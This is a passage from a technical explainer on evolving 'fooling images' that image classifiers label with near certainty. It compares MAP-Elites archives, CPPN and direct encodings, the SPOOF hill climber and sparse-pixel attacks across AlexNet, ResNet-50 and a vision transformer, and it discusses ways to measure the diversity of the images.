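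A separate search for each class, with 2,000 queries each, would take the same total number of queries, but each class would have only its own 2,000 challengers. Giving every class 2 million challengers of its own would take 2 billion queries. The archive's advantage depends on how often challengers from other classes win, since most of those 1,998,000 challengers may have no chance of winning.

### Coverage and QD-score

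Mouret and Clune measure an archive partly by its coverage, the number of filled cells divided by the number that can be filled. This is useful for robots, where filling a cell requires a design with the right height and weight. In the class-per-cell version, coverage is 100% after the first image, because that image fills every cell. Coverage becomes informative only with a threshold, for example if it counts only the classes whose champions have at least 99% confidence.

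Another common measure is the QD-score, where QD stands for quality-diversity, the family of algorithms that look for many solutions that are both good and different from one another. It is the sum of the champions' scores:

$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{c=1}^{k} p_c(x_c)$$

where $x_c$ is the champion of class $c$ and $p_c$ is the confidence in that class. In the three-class example, the QD-score starts at 1.20, rises to 1.45 with image 4 and reaches 1.95 with image 5. The maximum is 3. The score never falls, because the program replaces a champion only with a better one.

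The Oslo researchers' sound archive had 500 classes and reached a QD-score of about 300, so its champions had an average confidence of about 0.6. The QD-score doesn't measure how confidence is spread across the classes. An archive with 300 champions at a confidence of 1 and 200 at 0 has the same QD-score as one with all 500 at 0.6. Counting the classes whose champions reach 99% confidence would distinguish the two, giving 300 for the first archive and 0 for the second.

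Mouret and Clune define two further measures, which compare a run's archive with the best results from any run of any method. Both use the ratio of the champion's performance in each cell to the best known performance in that cell. "Global reliability" averages this ratio over all cells that any run has filled, counting those this run left empty as zero. "Precision" averages it over only the cells this run filled. With one cell per class, the two measures are identical because no cell is empty.

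None of these measures compares the images, so an archive of 1,000 similar-looking patterns can have the same QD-score as an archive of 1,000 obviously different ones.

### Whether the archive produces better champions

Nguyen and colleagues write in the fooling paper that using MAP-Elites instead of single-target evolution, which searches for one class at a time, did not affect their results, but they do not show the data. They also describe MAP-Elites as more computationally efficient.

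The same three researchers later studied the archive in their work on Innovation Engines, which combine a search for variety with a neural network that judges the results. They presented this work in 2015 and published a journal version, *Understanding Innovation Engines*, in 2016. Mouret and Clune report that the 2015 study found that MAP-Elites produced higher-scoring champions than a separate search for each cell, but they do not say how much higher the scores were.

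The two claims can both be true. Single-target evolution might also produce unrecognisable images that the network labels with near certainty, the result that mattered in the fooling paper, but need more queries. The archive could then have higher scores for the same total number of queries. The claims would conflict only if "results" in the fooling paper meant the exact confidence in each class for the same number of queries. Without the data, the fooling paper's statement is weak evidence that the archive makes no difference to the scores.

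Goal switches were not the main source of new champions in the Innovation Engine. They made up 17.9% of new champions in the image experiments, according to the Oslo researchers, which leaves 82.1% that were children of the champion they replaced. If the program chose parents evenly among 1,000 cells, only 0.1% of all children came from any one cell. A child was therefore about 4,600 times more likely to take its parent's cell than to take any other particular cell:

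$$\frac{0.821 / 0.001}{0.179 / 0.999} \approx 4{,}600$$

This is a rough estimate, because one image can hold several cells. It suggests that the search mostly improved each class separately. The other 17.9% could still have been important, since a switch can help a class whose champion is stuck at a local optimum. The share of switches doesn't show how often that happened.

The results for sounds were different. In the Oslo experiments, 63.2% of new champions came from goal switches, an average of 21.7 out of 34.3 per class. Yet separate searches for 10 of the 500 classes scored about as well as the archive on those classes, and perhaps slightly better, though the variance was high. If frequent switching leads to better champions, the archive should have done clearly better, and the researchers think the narrow choice of classes may explain why it didn't. The sounds from the separate searches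 had much more complex genomes, so the archive found simpler ways to reach similar scores.

If a single-class run uses as many queries as the whole archive run and gets the same score, the archive is still more productive, because it has produced a champion for each of 500 classes and the single-class run has produced one good sound. But the result does count against the idea that a search for one class can succeed only with the help of the other classes.

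Experiments that disable goal switching give more direct evidence of its effects. In *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites*, Dean and Cheney (2023) used CPPNs to evolve images that resembled a target picture according to 14 measures of image quality. Their archive had 100 cells, each with a random subset of these measures. A child replaced a champion if it scored higher on more than half of the cell's measures. With five measures per cell, they compared three rules for which champions a child could replace.

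| Cells a child can take | Mean score of the best image |
|---|---|
| Only its parent's cell | 1.09 |
| Any one cell | 1.18 |
| Any number of cells | 1.19 |

The scores are averages over all 14 measures, on a normalised scale. Nearly all the gain came from letting a child leave its parent's cell. Letting it take several cells, as the fooling search does, added only 0.01. With one, seven or nine measures per cell, taking several cells made no significant difference. The rule that distinguishes the fooling search from standard MAP-Elites may therefore matter much less than letting a child switch cells at all.

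Dean and Cheney also ran 14 hill climbers, each of which kept a single image and tried to improve it on one measure. Together they used almost the same number of evaluations as the archive. The archive matched or beat the specialised hill climber on nine of the 14 measures, even though each of its cells had to balance five measures. The ancestors of its best images had passed through almost half of the cells on average and changed cells about 100 times.

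These results may not carry over to classifiers. All 14 measures reward resemblance to the same target, so an image that improves on one will often improve on others. In a classifier, a rise in one class's confidence must lower the total of the rest. Dean and Cheney expect that their method may behave differently when the objectives are less aligned. Their figures also depend heavily on the overlap between cells. With five measures per cell, 97.4% of replacements were in a different cell from the parent's, but with one measure per cell, which is closer to the fooling search, only 47.4% were.

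*MAP-Elites Enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* offers some further support for the archive. Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2021) evolved the bodies and controllers of modular robots, and MAP-Elites found better robots than two searches that selected for performance, one of which also rewarded diversity. But the performances of robots with different bodies don't have to add up to a fixed total, so this evidence has the same limitation as Dean and Cheney's.

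The case for the archive is therefore strongest when someone wants an image for every class, because each query tests an image against all 1,000. For someone who wants only a starfish, about 99.9% of the children come from other classes' champions. Goal switching would have to be very useful to make up for that, and the sound experiments give some reason to doubt that it always is. A direct test on fooling images would compare the archive with single-class searches twice, first giving those searches the same number of queries in total as the archive, then giving each of them that many.

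## What the searches found, from AlexNet to a vision transformer

Nguyen and colleagues ran both encodings against LeNet many times on handwritten digits. By generation 200, LeNet's median confidence in the champions was 99.99% with either encoding. The direct encoding needed fewer than 50 generations to produce an image at 99.99% or more for every digit, while the CPPNs produced images at that level after only a few. None of the images looked like a handwritten digit.

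LeNet might have been easy to fool because it had overfitted to MNIST, a small dataset, learning peculiarities of those images instead of features that define a 3 or a 7. ImageNet has more than 20 times as many images, so if overfitting was the cause, AlexNet should have been harder to fool.

The direct encoding rarely fooled AlexNet with high confidence. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, and only 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. The CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, with high-confidence images in most classes. Training on a larger dataset therefore did not protect AlexNet against the CPPNs' patterns, although it seemed to protect it against the direct encoding's static in most classes.

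For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues gave AlexNet the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set, which it had not seen in training.

| Images | AlexNet's median confidence |
|---|---|
| Champions, direct encoding | 21.59% |
| Champions, CPPN encoding | 88.11% |
| All validation photographs | 60.3% |
| Photographs it classified correctly | 86.7% |
| Photographs it misclassified | 33.7% |

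The comparison slightly favors the evolved images, because each CPPN champion is the best of about 2 million candidates for its class, while the photographs are ordinary examples. The best of 2 million starfish photographs would presumably score close to 100%. Even so, a confidence threshold would do little to filter out the evolved images. AlexNet is usually much less confident when it mislabels a photograph, but a program that rejected every label below 86.7% confidence would discard half of AlexNet's correct answers and still accept more than half of the CPPN champions.

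### Repeating the experiments with more queries

The direct encoding may have scored low because AlexNet gives static a low score for most classes however long the search runs, or because the search stopped too soon. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiments with both the original number of queries and a much larger one, so their results can help distinguish the two explanations. They also ran the searches on two newer networks.

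One of these, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network like AlexNet but has many more layers, 50 in total. Convolutional networks pass small filters over the image, so their early layers respond to local patterns. The other, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer. It cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and each of its layers can combine information from all the squares.

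Gupta and colleagues used pretrained weights from the software library torchvision and kept them fixed during the search. They do not say which version of the weights they used, although torchvision offers more than one for some networks. They call ViT-B/16 "arguably the current state-of-the-art classifier" but do not support this with a comparison to newer models. The vision transformer design dates from 2020, and all three networks sort images into the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. The experiments therefore show whether a transformer can be fooled as convolutional networks can, but they do not test the larger models in use today, many of which learned from far more images.

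The table shows the budgets.

| Search | Population | Generations | Total queries | Queries per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original | 400 | 5,000 | 2 million | 2,000 |
| Direct, original | 400 | 20,000 | 8 million | 8,000 |
| CPPN or direct, extended | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 million | 50,000 |

These are the median confidences that the searches reached, over five runs of each:

| Classifier | Encoding | Original budget | Extended budget |
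|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 90.81% | 99.15% |
| AlexNet | Direct | 25.89% | 99.91% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 51.62% | 81.82% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct | 28.67% | 79.51% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 79.48% | 92.41% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct | 95.08% | 99.49% |

With the original budgets, the AlexNet results are close to those from 2014, despite a different copy of AlexNet and a different program. With the extended budget, the direct encoding went from 25.89% to 99.91%. AlexNet therefore does give some static images near-certain labels in most classes, and the direct encoding failed in 2014 because the search had not found those images.

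It is less clear why the longer search succeeded. The number of queries rose about sixfold, but the population also grew from 400 to 1,000. The mutation rate may have changed too, though Gupta and colleagues don't include it in their list of settings. Under the 2014 schedule, nearly all children after generation 20,000 would be exact copies of their parents, so the last 30,000 generations would have achieved almost nothing. Whatever the cause, the result shows that AlexNet is not immune to static.

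ViT-B/16 was much easier to fool with static than the convolutional networks were. With the original budget, its median was 95.08%, while AlexNet's and ResNet-50's were still below 30%. With the extended budget, AlexNet's median was slightly higher than ViT-B/16's, but its mean was lower (93.76% against 99.13%) because more of its classes had low scores. AlexNet was easier to fool with CPPNs, with a higher median than ViT-B/16 on either budget. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with both encodings in the extended runs, though with a median of about 80% it was still vulnerable.

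Gupta and colleagues also report a success rate, the share of target classes for which a search fooled the network. For the original direct search on AlexNet it was 65.4%, which looks surprisingly high next to a median confidence of 25.89%. Half the classes scored at or below that median, but only 34.6% counted as failures, so roughly 15% of the classes counted as successes despite scoring that low. Success presumably means that the classifier ranked the target class first. With 1,000 classes, a class can rank first with a confidence of 20%, but an image with that score would hardly be a fooling image. The success rates are therefore best read as upper limits on how many classes had real fooling images.

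### SPOOF, a search with a single image

Gupta and colleagues then tried a much simpler search, which they named SPOOF (Simple Pixel Operations for Out-of-Distribution Fooling). Out-of-distribution images are unlike the images a network was trained on. SPOOF is a hill climber with a single image and no archive, population or CPPN.

```
x = a black image                            (all values are 0)
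changes = 0
repeat T times:
    y = a copy of x
    choose a random pixel and one of its three colour channels
    set that value in y to a random number between 0 and 1
    if the target class's confidence is higher for y than for x:
        x = y
        changes = changes + 1
return x and changes
```

The program starts with a black canvas, which contains nothing resembling an object. In each round it copies the current image and picks one pixel and one colour channel, such as the green value of the pixel in row 120 and column 45. It replaces that value with a random one, such as 0.7, and runs the copy through the classifier. If the confidence in the target class has risen, say from 0.100% to 0.101%, the copy becomes the current image and the program adds one to its count of changes. Otherwise, the program discards the copy. After $T$ rounds it returns the current image.

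In the main experiments, $T$ was 50,000. Gupta and colleagues ran 1,000 such searches side by side, one for each class, so a full run took 50 million queries, as many as an extended MAP-Elites run. The images never competed or exchanged anything. The searches ran together only so that the graphics processor could evaluate the images in one batch.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
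| Median confidence | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |
| Mean confidence | 75.42% | 79.53% | 99.41% |
| Success rate | 89.12% | 96.04% | 100% |
| Pixels changed | 2.35% | 1.25% | 3.62% |
| Run time | 12 minutes | 35 minutes | 99 minutes |

The final images had roughly 630 to 1,800 altered pixels out of 50,176 (224 by 224), on a black background. A few hundred scattered dots were enough for half of ResNet-50's classes to pass 98% confidence, without a texture that filled the image or a great deal of noise.

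The medians make the search look more successful than it was, because they don't reflect the classes where it failed. On AlexNet, SPOOF failed to make the target class the top prediction for about 109 of the 1,000 classes. Its median score there was 96.85% but its mean was 75.42%, so the weaker half of the classes must have averaged only about 51% to 54%. The same calculation gives about 60% for the weaker half on ResNet-50 and about 99% on ViT-B/16, so the median describes nearly all the classes only for the transformer.

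Some of the failed searches might have succeeded with more time. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 colour values, and 50,000 random draws reach only about 28% of them. Most single-value changes were therefore untried when the program stopped, so a low score does not mean that the search was stuck at a local optimum.

The starting canvas also affected the results. A black canvas worked best, and a white one led to high confidence a little later. A canvas of random pixels gave the lowest scores. It remains mostly static, because 50,000 single-value changes can replace at most a third of it. From that start, ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool, while ViT-B/16 was still easy to fool.

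SPOOF also worked on LeNet, reaching 99.68% confidence within 500 queries per digit by changing 21.08% of the pixels. That share is much larger than on ImageNet, but LeNet's input images are so small that it amounts to only about 165 pixels.

### How few pixels are enough

SPOOF sets no limit on the number of pixels it may change. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki had earlier used a method that did, in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* (2020), but it ran into difficulty on ImageNet. They objected that the 2014 fooling images often contain traces of their target class, such as the stitching of a baseball, and that a classifier might be responding to those traces. To rule this out, they made sparse fooling images, each a single colour except for a small, fixed number of altered pixels.

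They found these images with differential evolution, the algorithm behind the one-pixel attack, using 500 candidates and five numbers for each altered pixel. To make a child, the program picks three candidates at random and computes

$$v = x_1 + 0.5\,(x_2 - x_3)$$

On CIFAR-10, the method worked well with some background colours but not others. VGG16, a convolutional network, classified a plain black image as a cat with 62% confidence and a frog with 35%, with close to 0% for every other class. With five altered pixels, the average confidence was 99% for each of the ten classes. On a blue background, five altered pixels produced 99% confidence for plane but 0% for car, dog, frog, horse and truck. ResNet-50 was harder to fool. Five altered pixels on black produced 0% confidence for car and dog, but with 125 pixels every class reached at least 95%.

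Kumano and colleagues blame some of the failures on the search, and their figures support this. For a bird on a green background, VGG16's average confidence was 74% with five altered pixels but only 31% with 25. A 25-pixel image can reproduce any five-pixel image by giving the other 20 pixels the background colour, so the best 25-pixel image must score at least as high, and the search must have missed it. Similarly, on a blue background, differential evolution never raised the confidence for car above 0%, even with 125 altered pixels. A method that uses the network's gradients to match its internal response to a photograph of a car did produce blue car images, though without a fixed limit on the number of altered pixels.

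The method mostly failed on ImageNet. Kumano and colleagues ran it with 500 candidates for 500 rounds, or about 250,000 queries per class, on PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-50, which classified 76% of test photographs correctly. Almost none of the five-pixel images fooled the network. A longer search, with 1,000 candidates and 30,000 rounds (about 30 million queries), did find one grey image with ten altered pixels that ResNet-50 labelled a centipede with 91% confidence. Gupta and colleagues describe the method as having failed on ImageNet, which is nearly right.

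SPOOF used a fifth as many queries per class as the five-pixel search and reached a median of 98.02% on the same type of network. The obvious difference is that SPOOF changed more pixels, about 1.25% of the picture on ResNet-50. Five pixels are 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 picture but only 0.01% of an ImageNet picture.

The mathematics of a simple classifier shows why the number matters. Kumano and colleagues consider a linear classifier with two classes, in which each pixel's contribution to a logit is its value multiplied by a weight. Let $\delta_i$ be the weight of pixel $i$ for the target class minus its weight for the other class. An image with $k$ bright pixels of value $R$ on a black background can reach confidence $M$ if

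$$\ln\frac{M}{1-M} \leq R \sum_{i \in I(k)} \delta_i$$

where $I(k)$ contains the $k$ pixels with the largest positive $\delta_i$. The left side is the lead in logits that the confidence requires, which is 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. Suppose $R$ is 1 and the best pixels each have a $\delta_i$ of 0.5. Five of them give a lead of 2.5, or 92% confidence, and ten give a lead of 5, or 99.3%. The required lead grows slowly as the confidence approaches 100%, while every extra helpful pixel adds to the sum. In a deep network the effects of pixels don't simply add up, so the formula is only a guide. But it fits the general pattern of the results, in which an image with five altered pixels often fell short and one with hundreds usually succeeded.

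Kumano and colleagues also tested several kinds of digit classifier on images with five altered pixels. With a common type of convolutional network, the best images on a black background scored 99% or 100% for all ten digits. A capsule network, which keeps more information about how parts fit together, never gave more than 21%. However, its confidence on real digits averaged only 20%, so some of the five-pixel images scored as high as typical handwriting.

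### The low scores of dogs and cats

In the 2014 CPPN runs, Nguyen and colleagues found conspicuously low scores for classes 157 to 286, which are dogs and cats. These make up 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes because it divides dogs into many breeds, while it has far fewer classes for other things, such as cars.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for why dogs and cats were harder to imitate, and both could be true. The first is that AlexNet trained on roughly 169,000 pictures of dogs and cats, about 1,300 per class, so it may have used more of its units for them and overfitted less. If so, larger datasets should make networks harder to fool. The second is that similar breeds compete with each other in softmax. In that case, adding more classes, especially closely related ones, should also make networks harder to fool.

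Kumano and colleagues saw the same weakness in their five-pixel images on ResNet-50, in classes 151 to 287, and they favour the softmax explanation. A pixel that raises the logit for golden retriever probably also raises the logits for Brittany spaniel, collie and dalmatian. This is especially plausible with five pixels, which can hold few features that distinguish one breed from another.

Neither ImageNet's surplus of dog photographs nor the competition between breeds in softmax can make dogs hard to fake on every network. SPOOF's mean confidence on ViT-B/16 was 99.41%, so the 130 dog and cat classes must have averaged at least 95%, even if the other 870 classes had all scored 100%. Yet ViT-B/16 sorts images into the same 1,000 classes as AlexNet, with the same surplus of dog photographs and the same competing breeds. These factors may only slow the search, or they may matter more for convolutional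 networks.

To test whether the low scores on AlexNet came from competition between breeds, one could take each low-scoring champion and add up AlexNet's confidences for all the dog breeds, as Lehman and colleagues did for their general "dog" cell. A total near 100% would mean that the image had fooled AlexNet into classifying it as a dog, but not as any one breed. A low total would favour the explanation that what AlexNet has learned about dogs is harder to exploit.

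### Patterns, populations and archives

Images can reach high confidence without the CPPN's patterns. With equal budgets of 50,000 queries per class, the direct encoding had a slightly higher median than the CPPNs on AlexNet, a slightly lower one on ResNet-50 and a clearly higher one on ViT-B/16. On the convolutional networks, the patterns saved queries. With the original budgets, the CPPNs had a quarter as many queries as the direct encoding, but their median was 65 percentage points higher on AlexNet and 23 points higher on ResNet-50. The direct encoding had the higher median on ViT-B/16, but its larger budget makes that comparison less informative.

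An extended CPPN run took 74 to 78 hours on Gupta and colleagues' hardware, while the same number of queries with the direct encoding took 2 to 6.5 hours. SPOOF was about four to ten times faster still. All three made 50 million queries, so SPOOF was faster because it did less work between queries. It did not always need fewer queries, however. On ViT-B/16, SPOOF took 13,700 queries per class to reach a median of 95%, while the original direct search took 8,000. On AlexNet, the original CPPN search had a mean of 76.74% after 2,000 queries per class, slightly more than SPOOF had after 50,000.

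SPOOF shows that a search for fooling images needs neither a population nor an archive. It can produce near-certain labels for most classes on all three networks by changing a single image and using a rule to decide which changes to accept. Gradient ascent in the 2014 study had already made high-confidence images without a population, but it used the network's weights, while SPOOF needs only the network's outputs.

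It is harder to tell whether an archive helps. The extended direct search and SPOOF both store pixel values and had the same total number of queries, so they come close to a comparison between an archive and 1,000 separate searches. The archive's mean confidence was higher than SPOOF's on AlexNet (93.76% against 75.42%), lower on ResNet-50 (71.52% against 79.53%), and almost equal on ViT-B/16. On AlexNet, the archive also had the higher success rate, 99.14% against 89.12%. Images from other classes may have helped the search with its most difficult classes, but that would not explain why ResNet-50 shows no such benefit.

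Besides the archive, the two searches differ in their starting images and mutations. SPOOF starts from a black image and changes one value at a time. The direct search starts from random noise and, at least under the 2014 settings, changes thousands of values at once in its early generations. Much of SPOOF's advantage on ResNet-50 may come from the black image, since that network was hard to fool from a random one. Running an archive search with SPOOF's starting image and mutations would separate their effects from the archive's.

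SPOOF is clearly more practical for producing a single image, because a search for one class takes 50,000 queries, while an extended archive run takes 50 million.

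## In what sense the evolved images are diverse

An archive run on ImageNet returns 1,000 images. Nguyen and colleagues were surprised by how varied these were and wrote of "a tremendous diversity of images". How accurate that description is depends on which images one compares.

| Kind of diversity | Example | Does the search reward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Between classes | The starfish and baseball champions look different | Only through one cell per class |
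| Between runs | Two runs find different starfish champions | No |
| Within a cell | One run keeps several different starfish images | No, a cell holds one image |
| Between features | Different starfish images activate different features in the classifier | No |

Even between classes, the search rewards differences in label, not in appearance. A change too small to see can switch a label, so the champions could all have looked the same to a person without losing any fitness.

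Each cell holds only one image, so there is no diversity within a cell. If a run produces 50 different-looking starfish images, the program keeps the one with the highest confidence and discards the other 49, however close their scores were.

Diversity between features is the hardest kind to judge by eye. Two images that look different may both raise the starfish logit through the same feature, such as an orange edge against blue. Checking this would require comparing the activations that the two images produce inside the network.

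### Lizards, toy dogs and digits

The best evidence on how descent and separate runs affect diversity comes from comparing the champions for three classes of lizard and three of toy dog. In each of two independent runs, the three lizard images shared one design and the three toy dog images shared another, but both designs differed between the runs.

The classifier may respond to similar features in all lizards, which would make their champions similar. The images are also often related by descent, since a child of one lizard champion can take the cell of another lizard. Ancestry probably explains part of the resemblance, because the two runs arrived at different lizard designs, and the classifier's features alone should have led both to the same one. In each run, the design that first happened to score well for one lizard could have spread to the others.

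The three lizard champions cannot be identical if the network assigns each one to its own class with high confidence. Suppose one champion gets 99% for the first lizard and 1% for the second, and another gets the reverse. The first lizard's logit is then 4.6 above the second's for one image and 4.6 below it for the other, a difference of 9.2. Apparently a fairly small change to a shared design can produce that difference.

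Separate runs sometimes find similar images. In the CPPN runs on LeNet, images labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same tendencies in 50 other runs. Images labelled 3 and 8 also often resembled each other, perhaps because an 8 looks like a 3 joined to its mirror image. Small CPPNs may be able to draw only a few designs that fool a digit classifier. The runs also lasted only 200 generations, which left the CPPNs little time to grow.

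Variety between runs does not require evolution either. Nguyen and colleagues started every gradient ascent run from the average ImageNet picture plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the brightness range. Different draws of this noise led to visibly different images for the same class.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that there are many ways to fool the same network for each class. Two runs can show at most two designs per class, and theirs showed two for six classes. The conclusion is plausible, but estimating how many designs there are would take many more runs.

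### What a measurement would need

The evidence for diversity across all classes is a gallery of images from five runs, with an average confidence of 99.12%. Nguyen and colleagues say they selected the images to showcase diversity. Five runs produce 5,000 champions, so they could have assembled a varied gallery even if most champions repeated a few dozen designs. The gallery shows that very different images can fool AlexNet, but not how different two typical champions are.

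Measuring diversity would require all the champions or a random sample of them, and a suitable distance between images. Pixel difference is a poor choice, because two independent patches of static differ by an average of 85 out of 255 levels at each pixel. By that measure, a hundred patches of static would be extremely diverse, though a person could hardly tell them apart.

A better measure of diversity is the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network computes from images. Similar images usually get similar lists. The embeddings should come from a different network than the classifier that the images fooled, because the search has already pushed that classifier's outputs apart.

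Inch, Chaiyapattanaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Evolve to Inspire*, use embeddings to calculate a Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. For $n$ images, it starts from a table $K$ of the similarity between every pair, where 1 means identical. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

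The score is 1 if all the images are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. Suppose the three lizard champions are identical, the three toy dog champions are identical, and the two designs have a similarity of 0. Two eigenvalues are then ½ and the other four are 0, so the score is 2 and the six champions count as two images. If the similarity within each group is 0.9 instead of 1, the score rises to about 2.7. If the second run's champions are included and the images within each group are again identical, there are twelve images of four designs and the score is 4.

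One could measure diversity between runs by comparing the champions that five runs evolved for the same class, such as starfish. Each class gives ten pairs, so 1,000 classes give 10,000. If these pairs are about as far apart as pairs from different classes, the class hardly determines the design. If they are much closer, the runs converge, as they partly did for digits. Images from random CPPNs of similar size would be a useful baseline, because some of the variety may come from the encoding rather than from AlexNet.

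### Innovation Engines

The choice of distance measure matters even more when a search selects for novelty, because under pixel distance each new pattern of static would count as novel. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune designed the Innovation Engine to avoid this problem by replacing the hand-designed distance measure with a network trained to recognise kinds of image. A church would then count as new in an archive of obelisks, but another patch of static would not.

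Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2013) had already used a trained network this way in *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX*, to evolve spaceships for two-dimensional arcade games. Their program alternated between searching for novel spaceships and training an encoder, a network that compresses each design into a short description. In the next search, the program measured novelty by the distances between these descriptions, so what counted as new changed as the program ran.

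The Innovation Engine that the three researchers built in 2015 was simpler. According to Lehman and colleagues, it had the same ingredients as the fooling experiments: CPPNs, a pretrained classifier and MAP-Elites with one cell per ImageNet class. Because the classes were fixed, it could explore the kinds of image the classifier distinguished but could not create new kinds. Lehman and colleagues call this exploratory creativity, as opposed to transformational creativity, in which the search also revises the criteria for what counts as interesting.

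Lehman and colleagues write that many of the resulting images resembled creative depictions of real objects. This is compatible with describing the images as unrecognisable, because "many" of 1,000 images can still be a minority, and viewers may see the resemblance only once they know the object's name.

Nguyen and colleagues also entered a selection of their CPPN fooling images in the University of Wyoming's 40th Annual Juried Student Exhibition, which accepted 35.5% of submissions and gave awards to 21.3%. The jury accepted the images and gave them an award, and the university's art museum displayed them. This is good evidence that people found the selected images interesting, but not evidence about the average champion or about whether the jury could tell which class an image belonged to.

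### From images to objects

In 2016, Lehman and colleagues extended the Innovation Engine to three-dimensional objects. Their CPPNs took three coordinates instead of two and returned the density of material and its colour at each point of a 20 by 20 by 20 grid. A standard algorithm wrapped a surface around the dense points, and a rendering program produced six views of the object, each turned 45 degrees from the last. The classifier was a version of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

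The fitness for a class was the product of the six confidences. An object with a confidence of 0.90 in every view scores $0.90^6$, or 0.53, while one with 0.99 in five views and 0.10 in the sixth scores only 0.095. Because a pattern that works from only one side scores poorly, the search favoured objects that looked similar all the way round, such as goblets.

Lehman and colleagues also let the background colour evolve, in case the classifier relied on it. A network trained on photographs may recognise a fish only against blue, for example. Evolving the background significantly raised confidence, while evolving the lighting did not. So the classifier's confidence depended partly on the object's surroundings.

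Each of the two long runs used 2.5 million evaluations, and one took about three weeks on a gaming laptop. In the better run, 18.2% of cells had champions with an average confidence above 0.85 across the six views. Cells for particular dog breeds and for complicated scenes such as a grocery store often stopped improving. The archive's diversity was therefore quite uneven, with convincing objects in some classes and poor ones in many others.

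To find out whether people saw the resemblance, Lehman and colleagues recruited 23 participants through a social media post. In each of 20 questions, participants ranked three images by their resemblance to a named class. One image showed an evolved object for which the classifier's confidence in that class was above 0.95, another showed an evolved object for which it was close to 0.2, and the third showed an object that the classifier confidently assigned to a different class. Participants ranked both objects from the named class significantly above the unrelated one, which never came first in the combined ranking for any question.

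People could therefore see something in common between the high-confidence objects and their classes. But the questions named the class and covered only classes where the search had succeeded. Beating an object evolved for a different class is also fairly easy.

Lehman and colleagues then had five objects 3D-printed and ran the classifier on photographs of them. It ranked "starfish" first for the starfish. For the jellyfish, it ranked "conch" first and "jellyfish" fifth, and for the hammerhead shark, it ranked "hammer" first and "hammerhead" eighth. The printed objects kept some of the features the classifier relied on, but usually not enough for the intended class to rank first.

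### A grid for one class

An archive with one cell per class can't keep several different starfish images. The simplest fix is to divide the starfish cell into smaller cells by features of the image, as standard MAP-Elites divides an archive of robots by height and weight.

Suppose the features are brightness and left-right symmetry. Let $I(x, y)$ be the brightness of a pixel from 0 to 1, with $x = 0$ at the centre of the image. The two features are

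$$b = \text{mean of } I(x,y) \qquad s = 1 - \text{mean of } |I(x,y) - I(-x,y)|$$

A perfectly symmetrical image has $s = 1$. Dividing brightness and symmetry into ten levels each, numbered 0 to 9, makes 100 cells. The fitness is still the network's confidence that the image shows a starfish, but each image now competes only within its own cell.

| Image | Confidence | Brightness | Symmetry | Cell | Result |
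|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 4, 8 | Takes the empty cell |
| B, child of A | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 4, 8 | Discarded |
| C, child of A | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 6, 3 | Takes the empty cell |
| D, child of C | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 4, 8 | Replaces A |

The program keeps C despite its low confidence, because it is the only bright, asymmetrical starfish so far. C then produces a child, D, that improves on A. If there were only one cell for starfish, the program would have discarded C and might never have found D.

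Some of the 100 cells can never be filled. In a dark image, mirrored pixels can't differ much, since neither is far above 0. The average difference is at most $2b$ when $b$ is below 0.5 and at most $2(1-b)$ when it is above, so

$$s \geq 1 - 2\min(b,\, 1-b)$$

If the brightness is below 0.1, the symmetry must be above 0.8, so eight of the ten cells at that brightness level are impossible to fill. At the next four levels, six, four, two and zero cells are impossible, and the counts are the same in the bright half of the grid. That makes 40 impossible cells, so a run that fills the other 60 has reached full coverage.

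Using the same grid for every class would give 60,000 cells that can be filled in total. One query would still let an image compete in all 1,000 classes, but only at its own brightness and symmetry. If the 2 million images of a CPPN run were spread evenly over the grid, each cell would have about 33,000 challengers instead of 2 million. The champions would probably have lower confidence for the same number of queries.

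A more serious problem is that the program can fill many cells with lighter and darker versions of one design. A grid produces diversity in the features its designer chose, but the designer may not care about brightness itself. More meaningful features, such as artistic style, are harder to compute. Inch and colleagues tried a MAP-Elites grid with axes such as style and amount of detail, and used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to place each image. The model put similar images in distant cells and rated quality inconsistently, so the grid worked poorly.

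### Distances in place of a grid

Inch and colleagues then dropped the grid and used novelty search. Their program, WANDER, starts from a short text prompt. A language model rewrites the prompt, an image generator called FLUX-DEV draws the result, and a network called CLIP computes its embedding. The novelty of an image is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours in the pool:

$$\text{novelty}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(I_i, I_j)$$

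A new image replaces the least novel one in the pool if it is more novel. The language model also receives a random instruction, such as to change the mood or the artistic medium completely.

WANDER reached an average Vendi score of 3.60, compared with 1.80 for an adaptation of MAP-Elites. Without the random instructions, WANDER scored 2.61. But the Vendi score is computed from the same kind of embedding that the search tries to spread out, so the measure favours WANDER. Inch and colleagues also report LPIPS, a perceptual distance based on a network's internal features, which does not have this problem. Adding the instructions raised LPIPS only from 0.79 to 0.80, so either they added little visible variety or LPIPS did not capture the variety they added.

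The same method could collect fooling images for one class if the program accepted only images the network classified as starfish with, say, more than 99% confidence. Without such a threshold, nothing keeps a novelty search within that class. Even WANDER, whose prompts all descend from the original one, drifted away from the subject in about one in five runs.

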